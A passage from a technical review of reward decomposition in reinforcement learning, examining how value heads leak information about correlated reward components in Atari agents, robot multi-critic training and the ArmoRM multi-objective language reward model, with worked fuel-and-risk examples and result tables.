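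In Ms. Pac-Man, R-Mask's overlap fell from 32.74 to −8.449, and fidelity fell with it, from 88.16% to 65.75%. With the masks on, the agent would choose a different action in about a third of states. It's tempting to credit the orthogonality loss with the first change and blame it for the second, but sparsity alone could have caused both. Two masks that each let through a random 93.2% of the screen share 87% of it. At 43.5% each, they share 19%, with no pressure on them to differ. Smaller masks also leave the agent with less to act on. (In Gopher the same arithmetic predicts a fall in overlap, from 24% to 1%, so sparsity can't explain the rise there.)

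The Q-Mask results are also hard to interpret. In Gopher, overlap fell from 5.63 to −0.24, but the masks let through more of the input than the Lite version's did, despite the sparsity loss. In Ms. Pac-Man, the masks almost closed and performance dropped by a third, from 29.94 to 19.75. R-Mask's performance dropped much less there, which makes sense because its value heads still receive the whole screen.

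Ms. Pac-Man is the harder test because its rewards depend on one another. The agent earns 0.25 for a dot, 1 for an energy pill and 5 for a ghost, and it can eat ghosts only for a while after eating a pill. Lu and colleagues found that the ghost and pill masks often looked alike, and they say that the dependence violates their assumption that rewards add up. The rewards still add up, but the components are not independent. Some of the overlap is correct for a value head, because a pill within reach makes future ghost rewards more likely. An accurate ghost value head should therefore respond to pills.

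None of the four measures tests for leakage in the heads' outputs. Fidelity depends on the sum of the values, which can be right when the individual values are wrong. The paper gives one example of R-Mask's reward heads in Gopher, from a step where the agent both hit the gopher and filled a hole. The gopher head output 0.827 against a true 0.8, and the hole-filling head output 0.199 against a true 0.15. These outputs are fairly close to the true values, but a hole-filling head that responded only to gophers could also have produced the 0.199, since RD2's leaky one output 0.21 to 0.24 for a gopher catch alone. Testing R-Mask's head on a catch with no hole nearby would show whether it responds to the gopher.

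### How decorrelation creates leakage

In the fuel and risk example, x1 and x2 each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9. If a designer sees that the two heads' outputs are correlated and adds a penalty strong enough to remove the correlation entirely, training will push the heads toward uncorrelated outputs that stay as close as possible to the labels.

If the outputs must also keep a variance of 1, there is an exact answer. *Optimal whitening and decorrelation* (2015) shows that the closest such outputs come from multiplying the inputs by the inverse square root of their covariance matrix. In this example, that means rescaling the sum and the difference of x1 and x2 until they vary equally. The sum, with variance 1.9 once scaled to unit length, gets a factor of 1/√1.9 = 0.725. The difference, with variance 0.1, gets 1/√0.1 = 3.162. Head 1 becomes

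h1 = 0.725 × ½(x1 + x2) + 3.162 × ½(x1 − x2) = 1.94 x1 − 1.22 x2.

The ridge penalty shrank the difference too much and gave head 1 a weight of +0.225 on risk. Decorrelation inflates the difference and gives head 1 a weight of −1.22 on risk, a leak more than five times as large and of the opposite sign. If an action raises risk by 1 and leaves fuel unchanged, the risk bar rises by 1.94 and the fuel bar falls by 1.22, so the user would conclude that dangerous driving saves fuel.

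Head 1's error is 31% of the variance in training and 238% once the correlation between fuel and risk is gone. Excess shared information is −0.83 nats, so a check that flags only positive values would pass these heads. The two outputs still sum to a multiple of x1 + x2, so an agent trained on the total would behave exactly as before.

A mild overlap penalty does less harm and can even help. As its strength increases from zero, the weight that the ridge penalty put on x2 falls from 0.225 through zero towards a negative value. The right strength is the one that makes this weight zero, but the output correlation doesn't show when that happens, because it is still 0.9 at that point and keeps falling as the penalty gets stronger.

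The problem can also arise with nonlinear heads. Funke, Vicol and colleagues (2021), in *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts*, prove that if two attributes share information and the features meant for each are forced to be independent, at least one set of features must lose information about its own attribute. If each set determined its own attribute completely, the two sets would share at least as much information as the attributes do, so they could not be independent. Language reward models face the same risk. ODIN penalises correlation between a quality score and answer length, but better answers may really be longer.

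### Penalising only the dependence that the labels don't explain

Funke and colleagues propose a different penalty. They ask for the two sets of features to be independent among examples that have the same value of one attribute, and then again among examples that have the same value of the other:

I(z1; z2 | s1) = 0 and I(z1; z2 | s2) = 0,

where s1 and s2 are the true attributes and z1 and z2 are the features meant for each. In the driving example, take only the drives with the same fuel cost. A correct fuel head gives the same output for all of them, however much their risk varies. The ridge head's output rises with risk and the decorrelated head's output falls. Both movements count as dependence on the risk head, so the conditional penalty opposes both leaks and leaves the correct heads alone. It wouldn't detect two heads with swapped names, but the labels take care of that.

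Funke and colleagues work out a linear case much like the one above, with a correlation of 0.8 and noisy inputs. The paper gives the noise variance as 0.01, but its results match a variance of 0.1.

| | Labels only | With independence penalty | With conditional penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1's weights on x1 and x2 | 0.81, 0.14 | 1.07, −0.46 | 1, 0 |
| Variance explained, correlation 0.8 | 91.9% | 69.8% | 90.9% |
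| Variance explained, correlation 0 | 87.6% | 65.0% | 90.9% |

In the first column, the noise has the same effect as the ridge penalty of 0.1. The head uses the correlation to make up for what the noise hides. This leak helps as long as the correlation holds, and leaving it in beats the conditional penalty by one percentage point. A designer who only wants accurate predictions on data like the training data has no reason to remove it. The independence penalty is the worst of the three in both rows.

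For real images, Funke and colleagues enforce the condition with an adversary. They group the examples by the value of one attribute, shuffle the other features within each group, and train a second network to tell shuffled examples from real ones. The encoder learns to make the two indistinguishable. They tested this on photographs of faces in which most of the men were smiling and most of the women were not. A classifier trained on labels alone failed on 49% of the rare non-smiling men, compared with 25% when the conditional penalty was added.

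The unconditional penalty appeared to do well when the test set reversed the correlation, but it did poorly on data that resembled the training set. The fuel example suggests why. If the correlation between fuel and risk flips from 0.9 to −0.9, the correlation between the decorrelated head's output and true fuel cost rises from 0.85 to 0.99, because the head's negative weight on risk now matches the sign of the correlation. Testing only on reversed data can therefore hide leakage.

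### When conditioning works

The conditional penalty is the better choice when the true components are correlated in training, that correlation may change later, and accurate labels exist for each component. If the true components are independent, as they nearly are in Monster-Treasure because positions are random, the ordinary penalty takes less computation, and the independence it enforces is correct. The computation needed for Funke and colleagues' method grows with the number of attributes and the number of values each can take.

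The conditional penalty requires accurate labels, which are hard to get. If human raters score fuel cost with independent noise of variance 0.5, as in the earlier example, drives with the same rating differ in their true fuel cost. Two perfect heads still correlate at about 0.77 among those drives, and the conditional penalty would push them apart, just as the ordinary one does. The method is better suited to simulators and games, which can supply exact component rewards. Even there, the shuffling requires discrete labels, so a designer would have to sort a continuous reward such as fuel cost into bins, and wide bins leave some of the correlation inside each one.

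Hu and Chen (2026), in *Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations*, show that a conditional penalty can remove useful information when labels are coarse, even if they are accurate. In one experiment, the labels record a handwritten digit's colour and whether it is even or odd, but each even digit also has its own typical colours. Conditioning on "even" doesn't account for this, so the penalty removes information that distinguishes one even digit from another. With the correlations reversed at test time, the conditional penalty scored 58.5%, compared with 79.2% for training on labels alone and 56.9% for an unconditional penalty. On clothing images, it scored 61.8%, compared with 77.8% for labels alone. On four sets of sensor recordings with natural correlations, the conditional penalty scored within a point of labels alone on three and did better on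 the fourth, with 78.8% compared with 72.7%.

Hu and Chen address this by using clustering to discover the subgroups, conditioning on them, and refining the clusters during training. This reached 85.2% on the digits. A safety component could have the same problem, because a single label such as "unsafe" may cover both speeding and tailgating, and only one of them may correlate with high fuel use.

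### Without component labels

R-Mask and RD2 never see component labels, which puts them closer to unsupervised learning. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018), Locatello, Bauer and colleagues prove that separating the underlying factors of a dataset without supervision is impossible unless both the model and the data have biases that favour the separation. They also found that people seemingly can't identify the well-separated models without supervision. The theorem doesn't strictly cover reward heads, because the total reward provides some supervision, but more than one split can add up to the same total.

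Properties are harder to separate when they are correlated. In *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) trained 4,260 models on images with correlated properties. Most were unsupervised, using six methods that favour independent features. In one dataset, larger objects tended to appear from particular viewing angles. When the correlation was strong, the models typically learned one feature for size and angle changing together and another for departures from that pattern, which are the sum and the difference from the fuel example. The paper's entanglement score for the pair was 0.38, compared with 0.08 when size and angle were independent. On two other datasets the score rose less, from 0.11 to 0.17 and from 0.16 to 0.20.

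They also prove that, under their assumptions, a model built on independent features can match correlated data perfectly only if it mixes the true factors, so better training doesn't solve the problem. But correcting the two mixed features with only 100 labelled images lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.17, and using 10,000 lowered it only slightly further, to 0.15. Training on pairs of images that differed in a single factor worked better and often separated the factors perfectly, even though the pairs preserved the correlation. A simulator can easily produce such pairs, which could also be used to measure a head's cross-sensitivity.

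Some recent methods don't penalise correlation. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) trains a model so that features from different images combine into valid new images. With up to three pairs of factors correlated, one standard separation score fell only from 0.84 to about 0.80. *SLAC* (2025), a method for training robots, chooses masks before learning the task. It uses conditional mutual information to estimate from random movements which parts of the robot's action affect each reward term, and gives that term's value head only those parts.

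## Robot control: several heads on one critic or several critics

An engineer usually writes a robot's reward as separate terms, such as forward speed, energy use and balance, and the simulator reports each one at every step. Unlike in the Atari experiments, the network doesn't have to discover the components, but it still has to learn the value of each. In most of these systems, an actor network chooses the actions and a critic network estimates the values that guide the actor's training. A designer can put all the value heads on one critic with a shared trunk, or train a separate critic for each component or group of components.

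### When a value head should respond to another component

Suppose a robot burns 1 unit of fuel per step and its goal is 4 steps away. Without discounting, the correct fuel value is −4. If a hazard on the direct route makes a careful robot take 6 steps instead, the correct fuel value becomes −6, although the fuel reward contains no term for hazards. A fuel head that moves from −4 to −6 has a cross-sensitivity of 2 units and zero leakage. A head that moved to −7 would have leaked 1 unit, and one that stayed at −4 would also be wrong.

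An engineer can separate the two effects by running the same policy from both starting states, which is easy in a simulator. The engineer then subtracts the difference in total fuel burned from the change in the head's output. The remainder is error, and if it appears only when the hazard is present, it is leakage.

Components can also affect one another by ending the episode. If the robot crashes on its second step, it stops burning fuel, and the correct fuel value rises to −2. An accurate fuel head should therefore predict a higher value when a crash is imminent, even though this looks wrong on a chart.

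### Each head's own best action, or the joint policy's

All of this assumes that the fuel head predicts what the robot will really do. In the standard version of the Hybrid Reward Architecture, it doesn't. van Seijen and colleagues let the heads share as many lower layers as the designer likes, and train head k towards the target

y_k = r_k + γ max_a' Q_k(s', a'),

where γ is the discount factor, s' is the next state and Q_k(s', a') is head k's value for taking action a' there. Because each head has its own maximum, the fuel head's target stays at −4 with or without the hazard. (If crashing ended the episode, the target would assume that the robot crashes as soon as it can.) This makes leakage easy to spot, since any response to the hazard is a fault. But the output no longer predicts how much fuel the robot will burn. The safety head's target meanwhile assumes the detour and gives 0. The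 heads sum to −4, which no route achieves, because the direct one hits the hazard and the detour costs 6.

*Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) shows that such a sum is too high wherever the heads disagree about the best action, and that this error can leave an agent stuck. In the paper's example, an agent stands against a wall with three fruits around it, each two moves away in a different direction. Moving towards one fruit takes the agent further from the other two, and the heads' values for that move sum to γ + 2γ³. The values for pushing against the wall sum to 3γ², because each head's target is computed as if the agent will go for that head's fruit on the next step. With γ = 0.9, pushing against the wall has a value of 2.43 and moving towards a fruit has a value of 2.36, so the agent pushes against the wall forever. This happens for any γ between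 0.5 and 1.

They saw this in Pac-Boy, a maze game with 1 point per fruit and a 10-point penalty for touching a ghost. With γ = 0.9, the agent walked to the middle of the maze and stood there until a ghost came close. Lowering γ to 0.4 made it nearly optimal, but it performed poorly once the researchers added noise to the rewards, because at that discount a distant fruit is worth too little to stand out from the noise.

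In their alternative, each head's target uses the action that maximises the sum of all the heads, rather than the action that maximises that head alone. The fuel head's target is then −6 and the sum is exact. Laroche and colleagues prove that this version converges to the best overall policy if every head receives the full state. Masks violate that condition. Hiding the treasure from the monster's head was right in Monster-Treasure, where the heads predicted immediate rewards, but a fuel value head can't predict the detour if its input leaves out the hazard. In Pac-Boy, each fruit's head received only the agent's position and whether that fruit was still there, so it had to approximate the joint policy. The proof no longer applied, but the agent still played almost optimally.

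Van Seijen and colleagues got their best fruit-collection results from the third option, heads that predict the value of acting at random. These heads worked less well in Pac-Boy. Random actions near a ghost often end badly, so the agent avoided fruit near ghosts and rarely finished the maze.

One variant of the fruit-collection network had no shared layer. Van Seijen and colleagues told each head which states had nothing left to collect, which reduced its input to a list of positions with a single 1 in it. They connected this list directly to the head, making each head a lookup table, so no signal could pass between heads through shared weights. Performance rose sharply. They credit the simpler input, but we can't tell from the experiment whether separating the heads also helped.

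### SAC-D: one critic, many predictions

MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, use joint-policy heads for simulated robots with continuous actions. Their method, SAC-D, extends soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that rewards the agent for keeping its actions varied and trains two critics to limit overestimation. In SAC-D, each critic has one head per component and one more for the variety bonus. An update works as follows:

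1. Take a recorded step, with its separate component rewards, and sample the next action a' from the current actor.
2. For a slowly updated copy of each critic, add up the heads' values for a' in the next state. Keep the copy with the lower total.
3. Compute every head's target from that copy: y_i = r_i + γ Q_i(s', a').
4. Move the heads of both critics towards these targets, and train the actor to increase the weighted sum of the heads.

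The second step matters because a simpler version, SAC-D-Naive, performed clearly worse than SAC. SAC-D-Naive takes the lower of the two predictions separately for each component, which makes its total too pessimistic. Suppose one critic predicts −5 for fuel and −1 for safety, and the other predicts −6 and 0. Both totals are −6, but the separate minimums are −6 and −1, which add up to −7.

Learning many values is harder than learning their sum, because errors that cancel in the sum still count when each value is learned separately. Suppose the heads predict 100 units of future progress and −60 of control cost, and then the robot falls over and the episode ends. Both true values are now zero. A critic that predicts only the sum is off by 40, with a squared error of 1,600. The separate heads are off by 100 and 60, and their squared errors average 6,800.

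This appears to be why SAC-D did much worse than SAC on Ant, a four-legged robot. Even an untrained Ant rarely falls, so the recorded data contained few endings, and each one produced a very large error. When MacGlashan and colleagues removed the endings from the task, the errors shrank and most of the performance gap between SAC-D and SAC disappeared.

### Where the gradients meet

A large error in one head can disturb the others through the trunk. Let two linear heads have weight vectors w1 and w2 and current errors e1 and e2. For a given input, gradient descent on the last trunk layer moves the features in the direction −(e1 w1 + e2 w2). The part that comes from head 1's error changes head 2's output in proportion to

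−e1 (w1'w2),

whether or not head 2 had any error to correct. Orthogonal weight vectors would prevent this. With fixed targets and a wide enough trunk, head 2's later updates can undo the disturbance. Value heads recover less easily, because a disturbed prediction also enters the head's own next targets.

The two gradients conflict when e1 e2 (w1'w2) is negative, so that each head's update increases the other's error. Researchers often count these conflicts, but the count doesn't measure leakage, because two separate networks can leak if they learn from correlated data, even though they have no shared weights on which their gradients could conflict.

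SAC-D's remedy is Conflict-Averse Gradient descent (CAGrad), which treats each component as a task and replaces the average gradient with a weighted combination that helps whichever component would otherwise improve least. In MacGlashan and colleagues' runs, the components with the largest errors received the smallest weights, so a rare fall could no longer dominate the trunk's updates.

They compared the variants on eight simulated tasks, with ten runs each:

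| Method | Average score over eight tasks | Ant | Walker with obstacles: training steps per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | baseline | baseline | 174 |
| SAC-D-Naive | clearly below SAC | above SAC-D | not reported |
| SAC-D | near SAC on most tasks | far below SAC | 142 |
| SAC-D with CAGrad | slightly above SAC, more varied | recovered | 26 |

On the walker with obstacles, the CAGrad version also scored well above SAC. But it trained at less than a fifth of SAC-D's speed because it solves a small optimisation problem at every step.

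None of these scores measures how much the heads leak, and CAGrad may not reduce leakage much, because it still converges to a minimum of the original loss. In the one-unit trunk from the worked example, that minimum is the leaky solution, so CAGrad would end up there too. It can protect a head from disruption during training, but it can't add capacity to a trunk that is too narrow.

### Checking the heads against what happened

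MacGlashan and colleagues checked individual heads on Lunar Lander, a task in which a spacecraft must land gently. They compared each head's prediction with the return later observed for that reward component. This comparison distinguishes leakage from legitimate dependence.

The landing head was wrong just after touchdown. Its output stayed flat while the true value rose, because the simulator waits before giving the landing reward and the observations don't change during the wait. A new network trained on the landing return alone had a typical error of 5.61 over the last 25 steps, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.52 with the true return. Adding a timer to the input reduced the error to 1.05 and raised the correlation to 0.996. Since the fault appeared in a network with no other heads, leakage can't have been the main cause. The same control would be useful elsewhere, because if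 a head makes the same mistake when it trains alone, the shared trunk isn't the cause.

There is more reason to suspect leakage in the crash head. The reward for crashing is never positive, so its value can't be either, but once the agent had learned to land, the head's predictions drifted to either side of zero. The drift was worst when the researchers cut the store of recorded steps from a million to 20,000. Some of the landing reward may have leaked into the crash head, or the head may just have been inaccurate; the researchers didn't test which. They capped the head's targets at zero and penalised positive outputs, which made the predictions easier to interpret without changing how well the agent learned. A cap like this removes impossible values, but it wouldn't catch a leak that moved the prediction from −20 to −10.

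Leakage would also distort the paper's main diagnostic tool, which measures each component's influence on the agent's decisions. The tool compares the direction in which the actor would change its action with and without the component. The difference is the slope of that component's own head with respect to the action, multiplied by the component's weight. If the crash head carried some of the landing signal, the measure would include some of landing's influence in the figure for crashing.

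MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge another limitation of joint-policy heads, which is that their predictions hold only for the agent's current policy. If a user lowers the weight on safety, a retrained robot might drive straight past the hazard and burn 4 units of fuel, but the fuel head will keep predicting 6 until the robot is retrained.

### The robot experiments of 2025 and 2026

The five recent robot studies below compare single critics, multi-head critics and separate critics on harder tasks. They measure return, success rate, speed or tracking error, but not leakage. Most of their results would look much the same whether or not leakage occurred.

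The reason is that they all use proximal policy optimisation (PPO). SAC-D's actor follows the slope of the heads' outputs directly, whereas a PPO actor learns from advantages, which measure how much better an action turned out than the critic predicted and depend largely on the rewards the robot received. If the actor trains on the plain sum of the components' advantages, only the sum of the heads matters, so a leak that raises the fuel head by 1 and lowers the safety head by 1 does not affect the robot's behaviour.

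Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution*, give a PPO critic one head per reward term and compute a separate actor gradient from each head's advantages. When the gradient g_i of a secondary term, such as a torque penalty, conflicts with the gradient g_j of a task term, they remove the conflicting part:

g_i ← g_i − (g_i'g_j / ‖g_j‖²) g_j.

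The task gradient stays as it was. Conflicts between two task terms, or between two secondary terms, are resolved symmetrically. Their ablation shows how much each part of the method contributes, as an average change in reward relative to ordinary PPO:

| Version | 13 standard tasks | 2 custom tasks | All 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-head critic only | +2.1% | −12.04% | +0.21% |
| With projection, all terms equal | +4.8% | −17.25% | +1.86% |
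| With projection, task terms first | +4.6% | +41.2% | +9.5% |

Splitting the critic into heads brought almost no improvement on average. The gains came from the projection and tended to be larger on tasks with more conflict (rank correlation 0.74 across the standard tasks). But the projection changes only the actor. The critic's heads still train together on an ordinary sum of squared errors, so any leakage through their shared trunk remains. That leakage could cause the projection to misidentify which terms conflict, because it uses each head's advantages to detect conflict.

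Vijayan, Cramariuc and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-critic Learning for Whole-body End-effector Twist Tracking*, used fully separate critics for walking, arm control and footstep timing in a four-legged robot with an arm. When they multiplied the walking or arm rewards by 5 or 10, the robot still learned both skills, whereas a robot with a single critic learned only the skill with the larger reward.

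Separate critics may not be the only reason for this result, because the method also rescales each critic's advantages to a standard size before adding them. Multiplying a reward by 10 multiplies its advantages by 10, and the rescaling cancels the change. Heads on a shared trunk could get much the same protection from rescaling, but rewards 10 times larger would still produce squared errors 100 times larger, which can dominate the training of the shared features.

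That weakness may not matter much in practice. *APEX* (Sood, Nakhwa et al., 2025) trains a walking robot with a critic that outputs two values, one for imitating an animal's gait and one for the task, and rescales the advantages in the same way. Tracking remained stable as the task rewards were increased, while versions with a single value got sharply worse. Neither experiment varies the rescaling and the separation independently, so either could explain the results.

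*Contact-Guided Exploration for Non-Prehensile Locomanipulation with Multi-Critic RL* (Tolomei, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) uses one critic with three heads, for the task, exploration and smooth movement, that share every layer except the last. A robot trained this way to push and drag furniture succeeded in 94.1% of simulated trials. Success varied by about 1 percentage point between training runs, compared with 9.7 for ordinary PPO. Part of the improvement came from gradually reducing the weight on exploration, since the robot tipped over more chairs when the weights were fixed.

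The same schedule also encourages leakage, because the weights multiply the heads' losses too. By the end of training, the task head's loss counts 75 times as much as the exploration head's, so training does little to preserve trunk features that only the exploration head needs. In the one-unit example with a correlation of 0.9, a trunk that served only the first component would carry x1 alone. The second head's best estimate would then be 0.9 x1, a scaled copy of the first component, with an error of 19%. Tolomei and colleagues use a far wider trunk, and they don't report how accurate the individual heads are. Leakage into the exploration head hardly matters for their purpose, since that head has almost no effect on the robot's behaviour by the end of training.

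The most direct comparison of critic designs, and the hardest to interpret, is *Critic Architecture Matters* (Yardımcı, 2026). Yardımcı trained a Unitree G1 humanoid to walk and reach for targets, once with a single critic for the combined value and once with separate critics for the legs and the arm. The two-critic version reached targets in an average of 6.5 steps while standing, compared with 22.6 for the single-critic version, and made twice as many valid reaches per 1,000 steps. But the test held the robot's fingers open, and the single-critic version had spent most of its training moving them. When Yardımcı let it move them again, its average fell to 8.3 steps. The two-critic version's speed advantage shrank from 3.5 times to 1.3 times, and its advantage in valid reaches from 2 times to 1.1 times.

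Even the remaining gap may be unrelated to the critics, because the two robots trained on different sequences of tasks, with different reward weights and update rules, and each had only one run. Yardımcı says the design "cannot isolate the critic's contribution" and calls for a repeat in which only the critic changes, over at least three runs.

Separation also has a drawback that a reach rate wouldn't show. The leg critic in this experiment doesn't receive the arm's position or its target. If a long reach is about to unbalance the robot, the correct value of the balance component falls, but the leg critic's estimate can change only once the body starts to move. The fuel head that receives no information about the hazard has the same problem. Critics with separate encoders can still share inputs, so a designer who wants accurate joint-policy values should give every critic the full state.

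### What separate encoders change inside the networks

The closest thing to a direct measurement comes from a different pair of networks, the actor and the critic. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on Procgen, a set of 16 video games with randomly generated levels. In some agents the actor and critic shared an encoder, and in others each had its own. The researchers then estimated the mutual information between the encoder's features and several other quantities. For PPO, separating the encoders changed it as follows:

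| Information in the features about | Actor's encoder | Critic's encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| Future reward | +37% | +41% |
| Which action led from one state to the next | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two states came one after the other | −96% | +324% |

When the actor and critic had separate encoders, each specialised. The actor kept more of the information that identifies actions and dropped most of the information that links one state to the next, while the critic did the opposite. Extra capacity doesn't explain the benefit, because agents with separate encoders outperformed shared-encoder agents with four times as many parameters.

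The table shows that the actor's features held 37% more information about future reward after the two networks were separated. A decrease might have been expected, because predicting future reward is the critic's job. Garcin and colleagues traced the increase to the data. The critic still affects the actor's training through the advantages, and this led the agents to screens that contained more information about future reward. The actor's encoder kept about the same fraction of that information as before, so the total amount it kept rose.

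Similar leakage could occur between separate fuel and safety critics, even if they share no layers, because they would learn from the same robot's experience. If the robot takes a detour whenever it meets a hazard, high fuel use and nearby hazards occur together in the data, and each critic can learn some of the other's signal. More varied driving, such as occasional long routes with no hazard in sight, would weaken that correlation.

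How far this carries over to two value heads is uncertain. Their jobs are much more similar than those of an actor and a critic, so they may specialise less when separated. Information in an encoder's features isn't leakage unless a head uses it. A direct test would train one network with a shared trunk and one with separate encoders on the same drives, recorded from one fixed policy. It would then add a hazard and compare the change in each network's fuel prediction with the change in the fuel the policy burns.

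## ArmoRM: nineteen labelled heads on a frozen language model

A language reward model reads a prompt and an answer and scores the answer's quality. Developers train it on people's or another model's judgements of answers, then use its score as the reward when they train a chatbot.

Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, wanted a score that people could break down into its components. If 60% of a high score came from an answer's length, a user should be able to see that and reduce the weight on length. Their model, ArmoRM, has nineteen named heads on one trunk, which they froze before fitting the heads. Training one head therefore doesn't change the features that another uses, so the heads can't disturb one another through shared layers as the robots' value heads could. Any remaining leakage must come from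 the features or the labels, which makes ArmoRM a useful test of gradient stopping.

### How the model works

Wang, Xiong and colleagues built ArmoRM in three stages:

1. They took a version of the language model Llama-3 8B that other researchers had already trained as an ordinary reward model with a single score. That training used the Bradley–Terry loss, −log σ(s_chosen − s_rejected), where σ is the logistic function. The loss pushes the score of the preferred answer above the score of the other one. They removed the output layer and froze the rest.
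2. They fitted nineteen linear heads by regression. Each head predicts one kind of rating, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, from the trunk's 4,096 features.
3. They trained a gate, a small network that reads only the prompt and outputs nineteen weights. The weights can't be negative and add up to 1. The total score is the weighted sum of the heads' outputs after a correction for verbosity. The gate learned from pairs of preferred and rejected answers while the trunk and heads stayed fixed.

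The heads come from several datasets:

| Dataset | Examples | Heads |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 35,000 | helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity |
| UltraFeedback | 240,000 | overall score, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness |
| BeaverTails | 30,000 | is safe |
| CodeUltraFeedback | 50,000 | complexity, style, explanation, instruction following, readability (all for code) |
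| Prometheus | 200,000 | score |
| Argilla-Capybara | 15,000 | overall quality |
| Argilla-OpenOrca | 13,000 | judge score |

An eighth dataset, of 2,400 maths examples, adds ratings for UltraFeedback's instruction-following head. About 200 people in the US rated the HelpSteer answers, while GPT-4 rated the UltraFeedback answers. Each answer has ratings only from its own dataset, and the regression skips missing ratings. The safety head was therefore never trained on an answer that also had an honesty rating.

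On RewardBench, ArmoRM scored 89.0, compared with 83.6 for the single-score model that supplied its trunk and 89.3 for a reward model with 340 billion parameters. These scores are for the gated total, so they don't show whether the head named "honesty" measures honesty.

### Why a frozen trunk can still leak

With a fixed trunk, the summed squared error splits into nineteen separate regressions, so the correctness head would have the same weights if it were trained alone. Freezing the trunk therefore rules out both kinds of interference between heads: competition for the trunk's capacity and conflicting gradients.

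Overall preference combines helpfulness, correctness, safety and style. A trunk trained to predict overall preference only has to get the combination right, and this training doesn't reward it for learning features that keep the four attributes easy to tell apart.

The fuel and risk example shows what this can do. Suppose the frozen features carry the sum x1 + x2 exactly, but carry the difference x1 − x2 with added noise whose variance equals the difference's own. Ordinary least squares, with no penalty at all, then keeps the whole of the sum and half of the difference:

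h1 = ½(x1 + x2) + 0.5 × ½(x1 − x2) = 0.75 x1 + 0.25 x2, plus noise.

A quarter of any change in risk appears in the fuel head. More labels won't help, because the noise is in the features. Unfreezing the trunk might help if its earlier layers still represent the difference between risk and fuel with less noise. So freezing the trunk prevents one kind of leakage but may preserve this one.

### Subtracting verbosity

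Wang, Xiong and colleagues found that most of the heads correlated strongly with verbosity. In the human ratings behind some of these heads, described in *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), helpfulness and verbosity correlate at only 0.26. This difference looks like length leaking into the other heads, although the ArmoRM team used UltraFeedback as its reference data, where longer answers may really be better.

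The gate can't remove this preference for length by itself. Its weights are never negative, so a mixture of heads that all favour long answers will favour them too. The team therefore corrected each head's output r_i before the gate combines them, using the output v of the HelpSteer verbosity head:

r_i' = r_i − λ_i v.

They chose λ_i so that r_i' has zero correlation with v on the reference data. For Pearson correlation, this means setting the covariance to zero:

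cov(r_i', v) = cov(r_i, v) − λ_i var(v) = 0, so λ_i = cov(r_i, v) / var(v) = ρ_i σ_i / σ_v,

where ρ_i is the correlation between the head and verbosity, and σ_i and σ_v are their standard deviations. This λ_i is the slope of a regression of the head on verbosity, so the corrected head is whatever a straight line through verbosity fails to predict. The team actually used Spearman correlation, which compares ranks. It has no such formula, because changing λ_i reorders the answers, and the value has to come from a numerical search.

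The right λ depends on the data. For the HelpSteer ratings of helpfulness, the formula gives 0.2555 × 0.9793 / 0.9287 = 0.27. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) presents a follow-up dataset with the same five scales, in which helpfulness and verbosity correlate at only 0.06 and the right value is 0.10. Using 0.27 on that dataset would move the helpfulness score's correlation with verbosity from 0.06 to −0.10, turning a slight preference for long answers into a somewhat stronger preference for short ones. A chatbot trained against the score may move further from the reference data than these two datasets are from each other, because it learns to produce whatever scores well.

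Even on the reference data, the correlation is zero only on average across all prompts. The same λ_i applies to a request for a proof and a request for a synonym, so the corrected head can still score long answers higher for one and short answers higher for the other.

The correction can also remove real quality, because it takes out everything correlated with verbosity, whatever the reason. In the driving example, with risk in the role of verbosity, it would turn a perfect fuel head, x1, into x1 − 0.9 x2. The corrected head's correlation with true fuel cost is only 0.44, and its output falls by 0.9 when risk rises by 1 and fuel cost stays the same. Similarly, an answer that is longer because it includes a step that others left out loses points for the extra length. If some helpfulness has leaked into the verbosity head, the correction subtracts that helpfulness from the other heads.

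ArmoRM applies its correction after the heads are trained, whereas ODIN addresses length during training. ArmoRM's correction changes only the total score, so anyone who reads the helpfulness head directly gets the uncorrected score.

The model card, RLHFlow's *ArmoRM Llama3 8B v0.1*, shows the gate and the correction applied to a random HelpSteer example, a request for synonyms of "beautiful". The correction subtracts λ_i times the verbosity score from each head i, so verbosity's final coefficient is its gate weight minus the sum of g_i λ_i, where g_i is the gate's weight on head i. In this example, that coefficient is −0.109. Code complexity has the largest coefficient, 0.199, and instruction following is third at 0.079.

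The question contains no code, and the code-complexity head was trained only on ratings of programming answers. But the gate was trained only on preferences, so it can give weight to any head that helps rank answers, whatever the head is called. An engineer who read the coefficients as an explanation would conclude that code complexity mattered most in judging a list of synonyms. This is only one example, though it was found without searching.

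### How much the ratings themselves share

Two correlated heads are leaking only if they correlate more strongly than the components they score. Helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.8525 in the HelpSteer ratings, so correctness alone accounts for 72.7% of the variance in helpfulness. Adding coherence, complexity and verbosity raises the figure only to 73.0%. In HelpSteer2 the correlation between helpfulness and correctness is higher, at 0.9430. The dataset's creators suggest this is because stronger models now write almost uniformly coherent answers, so an answer's helpfulness depends on its factual accuracy.

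*Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (2026) reports the correlation between two ratings in the original dataset and the correlation between the matching ArmoRM scores on answers from a language model. Estimating leakage requires comparing the two. The last column below shows the difference in shared information, calculated from each correlation with the Gaussian formula.

| Helpfulness and | Ratings | ArmoRM heads | Excess shared information |
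|---|---|---|---|
| correctness (HelpSteer) | 0.853 | 0.982 | 1.02 nats |
| honesty (UltraFeedback) | 0.635 | 0.870 | 0.45 nats |
| truthfulness (UltraFeedback) | 0.615 | 0.832 | 0.35 nats |

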